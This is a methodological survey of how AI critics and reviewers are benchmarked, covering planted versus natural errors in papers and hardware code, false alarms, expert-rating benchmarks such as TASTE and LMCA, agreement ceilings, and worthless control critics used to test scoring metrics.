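Counting false alarms can change how critics rank. In *SciReview*, domain experts planted errors in research texts that other experts had written. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, 62%, but this fell to 10% under a rule that gave no credit to any review with a false alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 45% under the same rule. The rule is too harsh for most purposes, since one false alarm doesn't ruin an otherwise excellent review, but someone choosing by recall alone would have picked GPT-5.4 despite its large drop.

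The obvious way to measure false alarms is to give critics an unaltered copy of each paper as well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet et al., 2026) did this for 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. For most of the twelve systems, under 10% of the complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false. The rate was higher for complaints about mathematics. Pooled across the stronger systems, it was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

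These rates probably make the systems look better than they are. A model first picked out the clear complaints, so vague or tentative ones never counted. The mathematics complaints also went to a checking module from Skepthical, a review system that the same team built and included in the test. If that module fails to confirm a valid complaint from a rival system, the rival could be marked wrong.

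Unaltered papers aren't free of errors either. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 published machine learning papers, and it reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. They then examined all 316 reported mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The true figure could be lower, because they were grading their own system and chose the 60 from papers with at least one potentially serious reported mistake. Even so, a benchmark that counted every reported mistake in a published paper as a false alarm would have mislabeled most of the 316.

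### Comparing reviews with and without the flaw

Comparing a critic's reviews of the same paper with and without a planted flaw can show whether the flaw affected the review, which recall can't. In a hypothetical example, a critic complains about overstated causal claims in 40% of papers with a planted causal error and in 35% of the same papers without it. Its recall is 40%, but it would have made most of those complaints anyway, since the error raised the complaint rate by only 5 percentage points.

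In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) broke the logical connection between papers' results, interpretations and claims, then compared automatic reviews of the altered papers with reviews of the originals. The broken logic had no significant effect on the reviews.

This sounds worse than any recall figure in this section, but the measure may be part of the reason. According to *FLAWS*, Dycke and Gurevych asked for ordinary reviews and measured how far the reviews shifted their attention towards soundness. A reviewer that mentioned the flaw in one sentence of a long review might barely have moved that score. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers from the same dataset, each with one planted error, and counted the error as found if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. The best system found only 27%, but some of the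 misses were errors it had identified in its working notes and left out of the final review.

Some models report far more errors when told in detail what to check than when simply asked for a review. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line set of instructions on what to check. On the astrophysics papers, the long version raised recall from 11.9% to 37.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28.8% to 61.0% for Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7. With the short request, Claude Code read the paper and replied, whereas with the long one it wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers. GPT-5.5 hardly changed on these papers, going from 60.5% to 61.3%. Recall with a detailed error-hunting prompt may therefore greatly overstate how many errors a model would mention in an ordinary review, though the size of the gap depends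 on the model.

### Who decides how hard the errors are

Critics have improved quickly on some planted errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes CRED, a benchmark for checking economics papers on the effects of public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of its planted errors. The best models found five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July, eighteen months after those early models.

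This is progress on a fixed task, but the 99% applies to papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper has several errors, which is probably normal, since Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per published paper. The CRED errors also come from a codebook of known types, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim it covers every kind of error. They measured precision on a different model, so the 99% has no matching false-alarm rate.

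Other benchmarks stay difficult because their makers removed the easy items. Litvak's first set of errors was too basic and the models found nearly all of them, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. The best system's 71 out of 100 therefore depends partly on when he stopped revising. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions. In one paper, he removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, and no system pointed out that the researchers might have left something out.

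The filtering in *FLAWS* shows how much such choices affect a score. GPT-5 planted 9,154 errors, and the filter for easy ones removed about four fifths of them. By the final filtering search, 1,358 were left, and the team discarded the roughly 53% that GPT-5 found. In the finished benchmark, GPT-5 found 30.9% of its own remaining errors. The conditions differed, since GPT-5 read the source files during the filtering search and knew that someone had broken a claim. But the benchmark kept only errors that GPT-5 had already missed once, which was bound to lower its score. Neither the 30.9% nor the overall 39.1% estimates the share of ordinary mistakes that GPT-5 would find.

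Filtering against a model can also put that model at an unfair disadvantage. *FLAWS* therefore ranks the critics without counting a model's results on errors it planted itself. This removes the direct effect, but errors that GPT-5 misses may also be unusually hard for similar models.

Grading errors by difficulty is more informative than filtering, because it keeps the easy ones for comparison. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors at three levels of difficulty. Among numerical errors, a subtle one was a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, a clear one was a swapped digit, and a blatant one was a set of percentages that added up to more than 100. Most systems found more errors as the errors became more obvious, and the systems ranked in nearly the same order at every level.

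That stable order is some of the best evidence that easy planted errors can help rank critics on harder errors. The evidence is limited, though, because "subtle" here mostly means small, and the subtle general errors even include typos. An error can also be large and hard to notice. The proof about the circle leaves out the argument that a shortest curve exists, which is a large gap, but a critic could easily miss it because there is no faulty step on the page to examine.

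Small changes aren't always the hardest to catch, and detection also varies by type of error. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5 found 85.2% of errors in experimental design but only 47.3% of small edits to formulas. A single ranking from subtle to blatant can't capture these differences, and Zubeldia and colleagues warn against comparing their levels across types of error.

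### The wrong mixture

Litvak points out that planted errors can mislead in two ways. They may differ from real errors of the same type, or each type may be realistic but appear in the wrong proportion. The second problem alone can reverse a ranking, as these invented figures show.

| | Critic X | Critic Y |
|---|---|---|
| Finds calculation errors | 90% | 70% |
| Finds omissions | 30% | 60% |
| Recall if 80% of errors are calculation errors | 78% | 68% |
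| Recall if 30% of errors are calculation errors | 48% | 63% |

If someone knew the true proportions, they could correct for this by reweighting the scores. Litvak considers estimating them from what critics find in ordinary papers. If critics catch only 10% of some type of error, the estimate would be ten times the number they report. He notes that this fails for errors no system can find. A more basic problem is that the 10% would have to be measured on planted errors, so the method assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally easy to find, which is what needs testing.

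The same assumption affects estimates of how many mistakes papers contain. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and their checker found 60.0% of them. If it also finds 60% of natural mistakes, the 263 confirmed mistakes in those 60 papers imply a total of about 438, or 7.3 per paper. If it finds only 30%, there are about 15 per paper. The study has good evidence that most reported mistakes are real, but no direct evidence about how many natural mistakes the checker missed.

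### The same critics on planted and natural errors

The most direct test is to give the same critics both kinds of error. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) did this for code that describes computer hardware. The natural bugs came from language models' failed attempts to write a circuit from a specification. The planted bugs were single changes to a correct circuit, such as swapping one operator for another. For 42 circuits, Mahmud had a correct version, one with a natural bug and one with a planted bug. Twelve models judged each version separately, without running it.

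| | Natural bugs | Planted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Caught | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| Correct version wrongly rejected | 22% | 21% |

The models missed three times as many natural bugs as planted ones, and ten of the twelve models missed more of the natural bugs. A change in strictness can't explain the difference, because the correct circuits were the same in both cases and the models rejected them about equally often. Mahmud suggests that natural bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model wrote to look right, while a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

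This 4-point gap is small for someone estimating how often these models catch bugs, but it would make an estimate of how many bugs get through wrong by a factor of three.

The result is also less certain than the 504 verdicts per column suggest, because they cover only 42 circuits. A few difficult circuits that many models got wrong could account for most of the 19 extra misses. Most models also caught nearly every bug, so the comparison can't show whether ranking critics on planted bugs gives the right order. The natural bugs came from language models, so they may not resemble the mistakes of human engineers.

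The natural labels needed checking too. In the full set of 120 circuits, Mahmud found six "buggy" ones that were logically correct and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six made up half of the bugs counted as missed. Leaving them in would have made natural bugs look much harder to catch than they are.

The gap is much larger in ordinary software. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on 100 planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes from well-known projects, scoring them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1 on both sets, but it scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. The researchers conclude that tests with only planted bugs overstate ability by an order of magnitude.

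The data don't support a figure that large. The planted bugs were in code changes of at most 40 lines, while 48 of the 50 real changes were over 50 lines, so no comparison within this dataset can separate the effect of planting from the effect of length. A program also labeled the real bugs by marking the lines changed in each fix as the bug's location, even though some of those changes were reformatting or unrelated tidying. When the team ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on a different set of 50 real changes, with issues that people had selected and described, its F1 was 0.364. The scores aren't strictly comparable, but poor labels probably caused much of the drop.

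The models' ranking also changed. MiniMax M2.7 came second on the planted bugs and last on the real ones, and GPT-5.4 mini went from last to third. This is not good evidence against ranking critics by planted errors, because the real scores are unreliable. The bottom two models scored 0.007 and 0.008 on the real bugs, a difference too small to rank them by.

No comparison of planted and real errors in research papers is as close as Mahmud's. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same review systems on planted errors and on real papers, but their measure for the real papers was rough. They paired a strong paper with a weak one, judging strength by citations, awards, acceptance and review scores, and checked whether the system made more comments on the weak paper.

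| System and model | Planted errors found | Made more comments on the weaker paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 83% |
| Single prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 80% |
| Reviewer3 | 26.5% | 80% |
| 'coarse, Grok-4.1-Fast | 12.8% | 66% |

The first three systems are nearly tied in the last column, although one found more than twice as many planted errors as the others. This shows that planted-error recall and sensitivity to a paper's general quality are different things, so neither can replace the other. It doesn't show that planted errors are misleading, because a paper can get few citations or a rejection for being unoriginal, and a system could comment more on such papers without finding a real mistake in any of them.

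Nguyen and colleagues also worry that models may plant the sort of errors that models notice. In their benchmark, one model wrote the errors, another filtered them, and language models were the reviewers. Their check found that 33 of 40 errors were valid, but this doesn't address the worry, because human experts may not care about a valid error.

### Known natural errors are a selection too

A benchmark of natural errors can include only those that someone found. *FLAWS* describes an earlier dataset with 91 annotated errors in 83 papers, drawn from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published work. Some of these errors were serious enough for the paper to be withdrawn, but people had noticed all of them, so a critic that does well on them may still miss the kinds of error that everyone misses.

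Natural errors are also harder to score. The withdrawal notes that Zhang and Abernethy relied on often didn't identify the exact error, which makes scores based on them less reliable. PubPeer comments can be mistaken, and a withdrawn paper may have errors besides the one in its notice. Planted errors avoid most of these problems because there is a record of exactly what changed. A low score on natural errors could therefore mean either that the critic is worse at finding them or that the labels are worse.

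### What a proper test would need

Mahmud's three versions of each circuit are a good model for testing critics on papers and proofs. The first version would be real work containing a mistake that was later corrected, and the corrected version would be the control. For the third, someone would plant a flaw of the same type in the corrected version, in a passage of similar length and difficulty. Each critic would read one version at a time, with the same prompt, and experts would grade its objections without knowing which version it had read.

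This design would separate effects that existing studies mix together. A critic's complaints about the corrected version would show how much of its recall comes from objecting to everything. Matching type and length would avoid the main problem in the study by Kumar, Bararia and Raj. Using the same experts for both kinds of flaw would keep planted errors from looking easier just because their labels are better.

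The natural errors would have to come from a source that doesn't depend on the critics being tested. If researchers found them by running GPT-5.5 on published papers, the sample would leave out the errors GPT-5.5 misses, and the test would overstate its ability. Authors' corrections to their own papers would be a better source, as would failed attempts to check a proof by computer. The corrections should also be too recent to be in the critics' training data.

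Mixing errors from different sources isn't enough by itself to show whether the source affects recall. Recchia and colleagues' collection is more varied than most because it includes flawed solutions by both models and experts. But the expert-written flaws are in answers to graduate-level science questions, and many of the model-written ones are in medicine, mathematics or code. A difference in recall between these sets could come from the subject as easily as from the source of the flaw.

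The test would need to report omissions separately. They are awkward to plant, because deleting a sentence from a paper doesn't always create a flaw, and critics did worst on them in Litvak's study. If omissions made up only a small part of the sample, recall on planted and natural errors could match overall but differ greatly on omissions.

How closely the two recall figures must match depends on how the score will be used. Planted errors are good enough for choosing between critics if they rank the critics correctly, even if they overstate every critic's recall by 20 points. But estimating how many flaws a critic has missed requires an accurate recall figure, and Mahmud's results suggest that this figure can be badly wrong even when the catch rates look almost the same. The two uses also need different numbers of papers, because a small sample may be enough to show that one critic is much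 better than another but not to estimate a miss rate of a few percent.

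## What can serve as the standard when experts disagree?

Expert ratings are the best standard available for research proposals and philosophical arguments, but a second expert often rates the same item differently. When a model's rating differs from an expert's, either could be wrong.

Some expert disagreements come from mistakes. For their TASTE benchmark of AI safety research proposals, Baig and colleagues recorded researchers discussing why their scores differed, and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Another 23% came from different expectations that experiments could in principle settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. But 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and tractability (how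 feasible a project is), and there may be no right answer about how to weigh them.

A rating is therefore partly a measurement with error and partly an expression of the rater's values. The calculations below assume that every comparison has a right answer, which for proposals has to mean something like the choice such researchers would make after careful thought.

### The best score a perfect judge could get

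Suppose two raters each choose between the same two proposals. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, the probability that each expert is right, gives p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, where A is how often the two experts agree. If they agree 77% of the time, as Baig and colleagues estimate for TASTE, each is right about 87% of the time. When one of them supplies the labels, about 13% of the labels are wrong, so a perfect judge would match only about 87% of them. A judge who makes as many mistakes as the labeler would match 77%, so 77% is not the ceiling on a judge's score.

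Wrong labels also shrink the measured gaps between judges. On these assumptions, a judge that scores 60% is right about 64% of the time. The true accuracy of that judge and a human rater differs by 23 points, although their scores differ by only 17.

When raters agree half the time, p is 50% and the labels contain no information. Baig and colleagues had this problem when they asked researchers to compare human-written proposals with model-written ones, without a discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the comparisons, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so this apparent tie could have occurred even if one kind of proposal had been much better.

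The 87% figure also depends on how the raters' errors arise. Each of these invented situations produces 77% agreement.

| How the raters behave | Labels that are right, which is also a perfect judge's score |
|---|---|
| Equally accurate, on equally hard pairs | 87% |
| Always right on 54% of pairs, guessing on the rest | 77% |
| The rater who checks the labels is right 80% of the time, and the one who supplies them is better | 95% |
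| Both wrong on the same 10% of pairs because of a shared bias, with independent errors elsewhere | 76% |

The shared bias is the most troubling case. A judge with the same bias and no other faults would score 86%, ten points more than a perfect judge. Adding raters from the same community wouldn't reveal the bias, because they would probably share it.

### How TASTE gets its labels

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts describing a research problem. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored the proposals for each prompt from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing them with a partner. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the two who were not part of that discussion, because partners who had talked each other into the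 same mistake would otherwise have counted as agreeing.

The table shows how often researchers agreed about two proposals for the same prompt, depending on how confident the first researcher was.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only among strongly confident judgements, not overall. Either it improved those judgements or it taught researchers which ones deserved confidence, and both would help in choosing labels. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so pooling two opinions doesn't explain the gain. But each of these figures for confident judgements rests on 70 comparisons or fewer, and a difference of nine points could be due to chance.

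The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Each proposal can appear in at most ten pairs. These rules leave 92 pairs, 18 with two proposals for the same prompt and 74 with proposals for different prompts.

When the two proposals came from different prompts, often no outside researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal separately, possibly from two different people, and checked whether the higher score went to the proposal that the label favoured. This gave the 77% estimate, based on the 85 pairs that didn't tie. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, which would put a perfect judge's score at about 91%. The lower estimate includes some extra noise, since one person may give a 3 where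 another would give a 4.

### Does the filtering remove the hard cases?

TASTE tests models only on strongly confident preferences with a two-point gap, which removes most of the cases that were hard for the researchers. After discussion, the researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same prompt. Of these, 65 were strongly confident, and 19 of those also had a two-point gap, so the test covers roughly the clearest twentieth of such judgements.

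A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that misses differences the researchers found obvious probably can't be trusted with close calls.

The filter relies on one researcher's confidence and scores, so it doesn't guarantee agreement. For 16 of the 92 pairs, the outside researchers favoured the other proposal on balance. If Baig and colleagues had dropped those pairs too, the 77% would have risen automatically and stopped being evidence that the labels were good.

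### Why do models score near chance?

The 19 models in the study averaged 52%, ranging from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Fable 5. Guessing would produce about the same results on only 92 pairs. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, and the scores would have been about as spread out as they were.

The ranking of the models is therefore close to worthless, and it also depends on the prompt. The main test asked models to predict a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgement instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 also reached 62%. Some separate evidence suggests that Fable 5 isn't just guessing, since its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

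The small sample is a less convincing explanation for the gap between models and people, since a typical model scored 25 points below the researchers. The gap is less certain for Fable 5. Four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs, and without them the researchers' agreement falls to about 70% while Fable 5's score rises to 62%. An eight-point gap on the remaining 52 pairs could easily be chance, although most other models did worse on those 52 than on the full set.

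Bad labels probably aren't the main cause of the low scores either. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so the benchmark depends heavily on one person's taste. But for 63 pairs, the outside researchers on balance agreed with the label. If raters are equally accurate and err independently, a label that a second rater confirms is right about 98% of the time. Fable 5 still scored only 64% on those pairs, and Kimi K3, the second-best model, scored 57%. If the models judged well and label errors were lowering their scores, both should have scored far higher on these pairs.

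Baig and colleagues found two ways in which the models' judgments departed from the researchers'. The first appeared when both proposals answered the same prompt. The rubric told everyone to judge the ideas themselves, not how well they answered the prompt. Yet for these pairs, 42% of the models' justifications relied mainly on how well the proposals answered the prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts were different. Fable 5 got 31% of the same-prompt pairs right when it could see the prompt and 47% when it couldn't. There were only 18 such pairs, but most of the other models also did better without the prompt. A model with no relevant information would score about 50%, so a score well below that suggests the model is applying a criterion that conflicts with the labels.

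The second difference is in how the models weigh importance and novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models to compare each pair separately on importance, tractability and novelty. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their importance judgments (0.56 to 0.83), but those judgments barely predicted the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty judgments predicted the researchers' choices better (0.36 to 0.51) but had little connection with the models' own preferences. The models could apparently detect something the researchers liked but gave it little weight.

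That is a fault only if the researchers were right to favour those proposals, and measuring agreement with them can't show whether they were. The near-chance scores are good evidence that these models don't share the researchers' preferences, but weaker evidence that the models can't find what is wrong with a proposal, because the models never have to name a flaw in TASTE for an expert to check.

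### Rating the argument instead of the conclusion

Another way to get a better standard is to ask experts a question they disagree about less. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, point out that philosophers may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true but can often agree on whether a particular objection to it works. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs short texts defending a position with critiques of them. LMCA is closer than TASTE to evaluating critics, because its experts rate attempts to find a flaw.

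One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only reports a belief and could be true even if Bertie had no such duty. Another critique is that the second premise isn't purely factual, because saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true includes saying that her moral beliefs are true. Three experts rated the first critique between 0 and 0.05 overall and the second between 0.95 and 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave the first 0.9.

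The two critiques open with the same words and attack the same argument, so it would be hard to tell them apart with any score based on topic or style. The experts agreed almost perfectly, which shows that a philosophical question can have a clear answer at this level.

Many cases are less clear. One text argues that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique replies that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find that principle plausible, but there are well-known objections to it, and raters must decide whether to take them into account. Cooper and colleagues found that differences in how people interpreted a text or critique caused more trouble than disagreement about the philosophical conclusion.

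### How LMCA scores a model

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings, according to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Each rating covers seven dimensions:

- centrality, or how much the point under attack matters to the position
- strength, or how well the attack on that point succeeds
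- correctness of the critique's claims
- clarity
- dead weight, or how much of the critique is irrelevant
- whether the critique sticks to a single issue
- overall quality.

Centrality and strength are hard to separate. If a critique refutes a minor claim, one rater might call it a strong attack on a peripheral point and another a weak attack on the main conclusion. In the first release, Cooper and colleagues therefore multiplied the two ratings and compared only the product.

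They also avoided mean squared error, a common way to compare numerical ratings, because it rewards hedging. Suppose experts rate every critique either 0 or 1, and a model picks the right rating 80% of the time. Its mean squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1. Hedging with 0.2 or 0.8 lowers the error to 0.16, even though the model judges the critiques no better.

One alternative score is based only on how a model ranks critiques of the same text. If experts rate two critiques 0.9 and 0.2 and the model prefers the worse one, it loses 0.7 points. If the ratings are 0.45 and 0.43, it loses only 0.02, because a difference that small may be noise. Epoch AI, which publishes the results, describes the simpler headline score now in use as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100.

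Hedging of this kind doesn't affect a correlation, but a correlation compares critiques of different texts as well as of the same text. In the first release, Cooper and colleagues warned that model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the long critiques they had written themselves were almost always strong. A model that could recognise who wrote a critique would therefore do fairly well on this measure without following the argument.

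Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement among experts that the best possible judge would score about 85. The reasoning resembles the calculation for TASTE. If expert ratings equal true quality plus independent noise, a perfect judge's correlation with them is the square root of the correlation between two equally noisy sets of ratings. A ceiling of 85, or a correlation of 0.85, would mean that the two sets correlate at about 0.72. On the same assumption, a judge whose ratings correlate with true quality at 0.80 would score 0.80 × 0.85 × 100, or 68.

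### Can discussion fix the ratings?

To test the ratings, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate up to 52 critiques independently and then discuss them for seven to eight hours. They measured how far each person's ratings were from the final average on a scale that combines the dimensions, where 0 is a perfect match. The distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a distance of 0.169.

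The group ended with only three large disagreements. Some people agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed on whether its conclusion was true, which supports rating arguments instead of conclusions.

The final ratings make the standard look more reliable than it is. The raters all talked to one another, so a persuasive but mistaken rater could have moved everyone in the same direction. The instructions told them to change a rating only in response to an argument, which discourages deference but doesn't stop a bad argument from persuading people. Baig and colleagues' comparison with people outside the discussion is a better check. For LMCA, the ratings made before discussion are a safer estimate of how much independent experts disagree.

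Much of the improvement may not require a meeting. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in the dataset, and her first ratings were 0.123 from the final average. After she rechecked most of them, before seeing anyone else's, the distance fell to 0.077. Her own ratings were part of that average, which makes both distances slightly smaller. Still, asking an expert to recheck her ratings is much cheaper than finding five more experts.

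LMCA partly measures agreement with one careful philosopher. She rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and many of them have no other rating. LMCA can't correct for views that she holds consistently. TASTE similarly relies on one researcher.

### Training a judge on the ratings

Expert ratings can also show what a judge gets wrong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment in which Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, had to rate LMCA critiques with a single digit. In one test set, experts rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or lower. These are the original model's ratings of them, converted to the same scale.

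| Origin of the poor critique | Number | Average rating | Rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% |
| Written by a person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% |

After training on expert ratings of other critiques, the model rated none of the 100 critiques at 0.9 or higher. Across five train/test splits, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8.

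The original model may have overrated critiques because their prose was fluent and confident. But the 29% probably overstates how often it would overrate ordinary model-written critiques. When Cooper and colleagues chose model-written critiques for LMCA, they looked for ones that their best LLM judges disagreed on or had rated highly, sometimes wrongly. Many of the poor critiques are therefore in the dataset because a judge overrated them.

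The trained model could also have learned to distrust a certain style without following the arguments any better. To check this, the team reworded the critiques and separately translated them into Mandarin. The improvement remained after rewording, but in Mandarin the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five test sets. Longer training on one of the sets cut the ranking error by about half in English and by 44% in Mandarin, so the weak transfer may have come from stopping training too early.

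These tests make it unlikely that the model had memorised phrases, but they can't rule out cues that survive rewording, such as length, a concrete example or a familiar type of objection. The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument suggest a harder test, in which a small change turns a good critique into a bad one but keeps its length, style and topic the same. A judge that was following the argument would give the changed version a lower rating.

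Rewording also can't show whether the judge learned to recognise good arguments or one expert's taste, because the test ratings come from the same source as the training ratings. Comparing the judge with raters who didn't contribute to the training data would help distinguish the two.

### Standards that don't rely on expert ratings

Researchers have tried at least three substitutes for expert ratings, each of which avoids some of these problems and introduces others.

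*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) uses later citations as the standard, ranking research ideas by how quickly the resulting papers gathered them. The team took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and measured citations per month over the first 15 months. Models read summaries of the ideas without the results and chose one idea from each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly.

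Citations don't depend on a small panel's taste, but they partly reflect how famous the authors are and how much computing power they had. A seriously flawed paper can attract many citations, some of them from people pointing out the flaw. The test of whether models could predict citations from a summary included only papers with at least 20 citations, so it left out ideas that failed completely, which are the ones a good critic should catch. It also had no human comparison, so the models' poor results may only mean that nobody can make this prediction from a summary.

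**Logical consistency.** The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA with two other tests. One of them, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model shouldn't consider it more likely that A and B are both true than that A is true. The full set has nearly 14,000 model-generated constraints, but the index uses only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved themselves.

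A verifier could also be tested for consistency. If it gives a proof a 90% chance of being correct but gives one essential step only a 60% chance, at least one of those numbers is wrong, and we can tell without an expert reading the proof. But consistent answers can all be wrong. A verifier that gave every proof and every step a 99% chance of being correct would pass this test and find no flaws.

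Consistency therefore works better as a warning than as a score. The index gives LMCA a weight of 60%, ACCoRD 20% and a set of decision theory questions with known answers 20%. A model could gain two points on the index by scoring ten points higher for consistency on ACCoRD, without judging any argument better. Cooper and colleagues estimate the index's ceiling at 91, which corresponds to 85 on LMCA and perfect scores on the other two parts. Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6, although it had scored only 51% on TASTE's main test. The index and TASTE may measure different abilities, or the TASTE score may be noise.

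One possible standard is whether an answer survives criticism. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as correct if no critic can prove it wrong within a fixed budget. A critic must provide a witness, such as a counterexample, that someone can check without understanding the whole answer. Other models vote on whether the criticism is valid, and people decide when the vote isn't unanimous.

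Eight models answered mathematics questions written by one another, and their ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with rankings from three mathematics competitions. Replacing the human decisions with a weak model's hardly changed the ranking. This fits evidence from proof-checking that confirming an alleged flaw is easier than finding one.

Surviving criticism doesn't make an answer correct, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment, each answer was criticized only by the model that had written the question, which was sometimes GPT-3.5. Stronger critics would help, but they could all miss the same flaw. A new critic that found that flaw could still get credit if it supplied a witness.

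The method also requires flaws that someone can demonstrate. Marro and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and leave open whether it could work for ethics or policy. Some disagreements in those fields would meet this requirement. For example, the flaw in the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument can be shown with a simple case in which she holds the belief and Bertie has no duty to marry. In TASTE, misreadings and ignorance of earlier work caused about a quarter of the disagreements, and a researcher could settle many of those by quoting the passage or producing the earlier paper.

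Evaluators could therefore ask raters to settle the checkable points first and then rate the work again independently. Any remaining disagreement would mostly concern predictions and values. For those items, reporting how the experts split would be more accurate than choosing one label and counting every other answer as a mistake.

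## How can a metric be tested without new expert labels?

Expert labels are slow to collect, and experts disagree on some questions. An evaluator can still learn a good deal about a metric without new labels by scoring deliberately ruined critiques. If a ruined critique gets a high score, the metric needs repair. Passing is weaker evidence that the metric works, because each test rules out only some of the ways it can fail.

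### Critics that should score near the floor

Three worthless critics, which serve as controls, cover most of the failures described so far:

- One rejects everything and gives no reason.
- One attaches the same list of generic complaints to every piece of work, such as missing cases, unjustified steps and unclear notation.
- One supplies good critiques of the wrong work. To build it, an evaluator takes a real critic's correct rejections and exchanges them, so that each flawed proof gets a critique of a different flawed proof. The verdicts stay right, but the reasons no longer apply.

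The table uses invented numbers to show how these critics would score on several metrics, given 50 correct and 50 flawed proofs of the same theorem. The real critic finds the flaw in 30 of the flawed proofs and accepts the other 70 proofs. The last two columns give the share of flawed proofs on which each critic gets credit.

| Critic | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Keyword checklist | Match with the expert's note |
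|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real critic | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic list | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Misplaced critiques | 60% | 80% | 60% | 0% |

TNR fails on all three controls. Balanced accuracy gives the first two its minimum score of 50%, but can't distinguish misplaced critiques from real ones. The keyword checklist fails on the list, which includes every term, and on the misplaced critiques, because critiques of the same theorem use much the same words. Matching passes only because the table assumes a judge that never makes mistakes. An evaluator using a real judge would want to measure the results in the last column.

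Controls can also expose problems in published scoring rules. Kong and colleagues give half credit for a right verdict with the wrong reasons. A critic that rejected every proof with the same irrelevant complaint would therefore have a TNR of 50% even after they grade the reasons, higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8. It would score poorly on balanced F1, the study's main score, because its TPR would be zero.

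Balanced F1 is less reliable when critiques are misplaced. If every critique by GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting were about the wrong proof, half credit for wrong reasons would still give it a TNR of 36.7% and a balanced F1 of about 50, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.8 scored with its real critiques. If wrong reasons received no credit, GPT-5.5's score would be zero.

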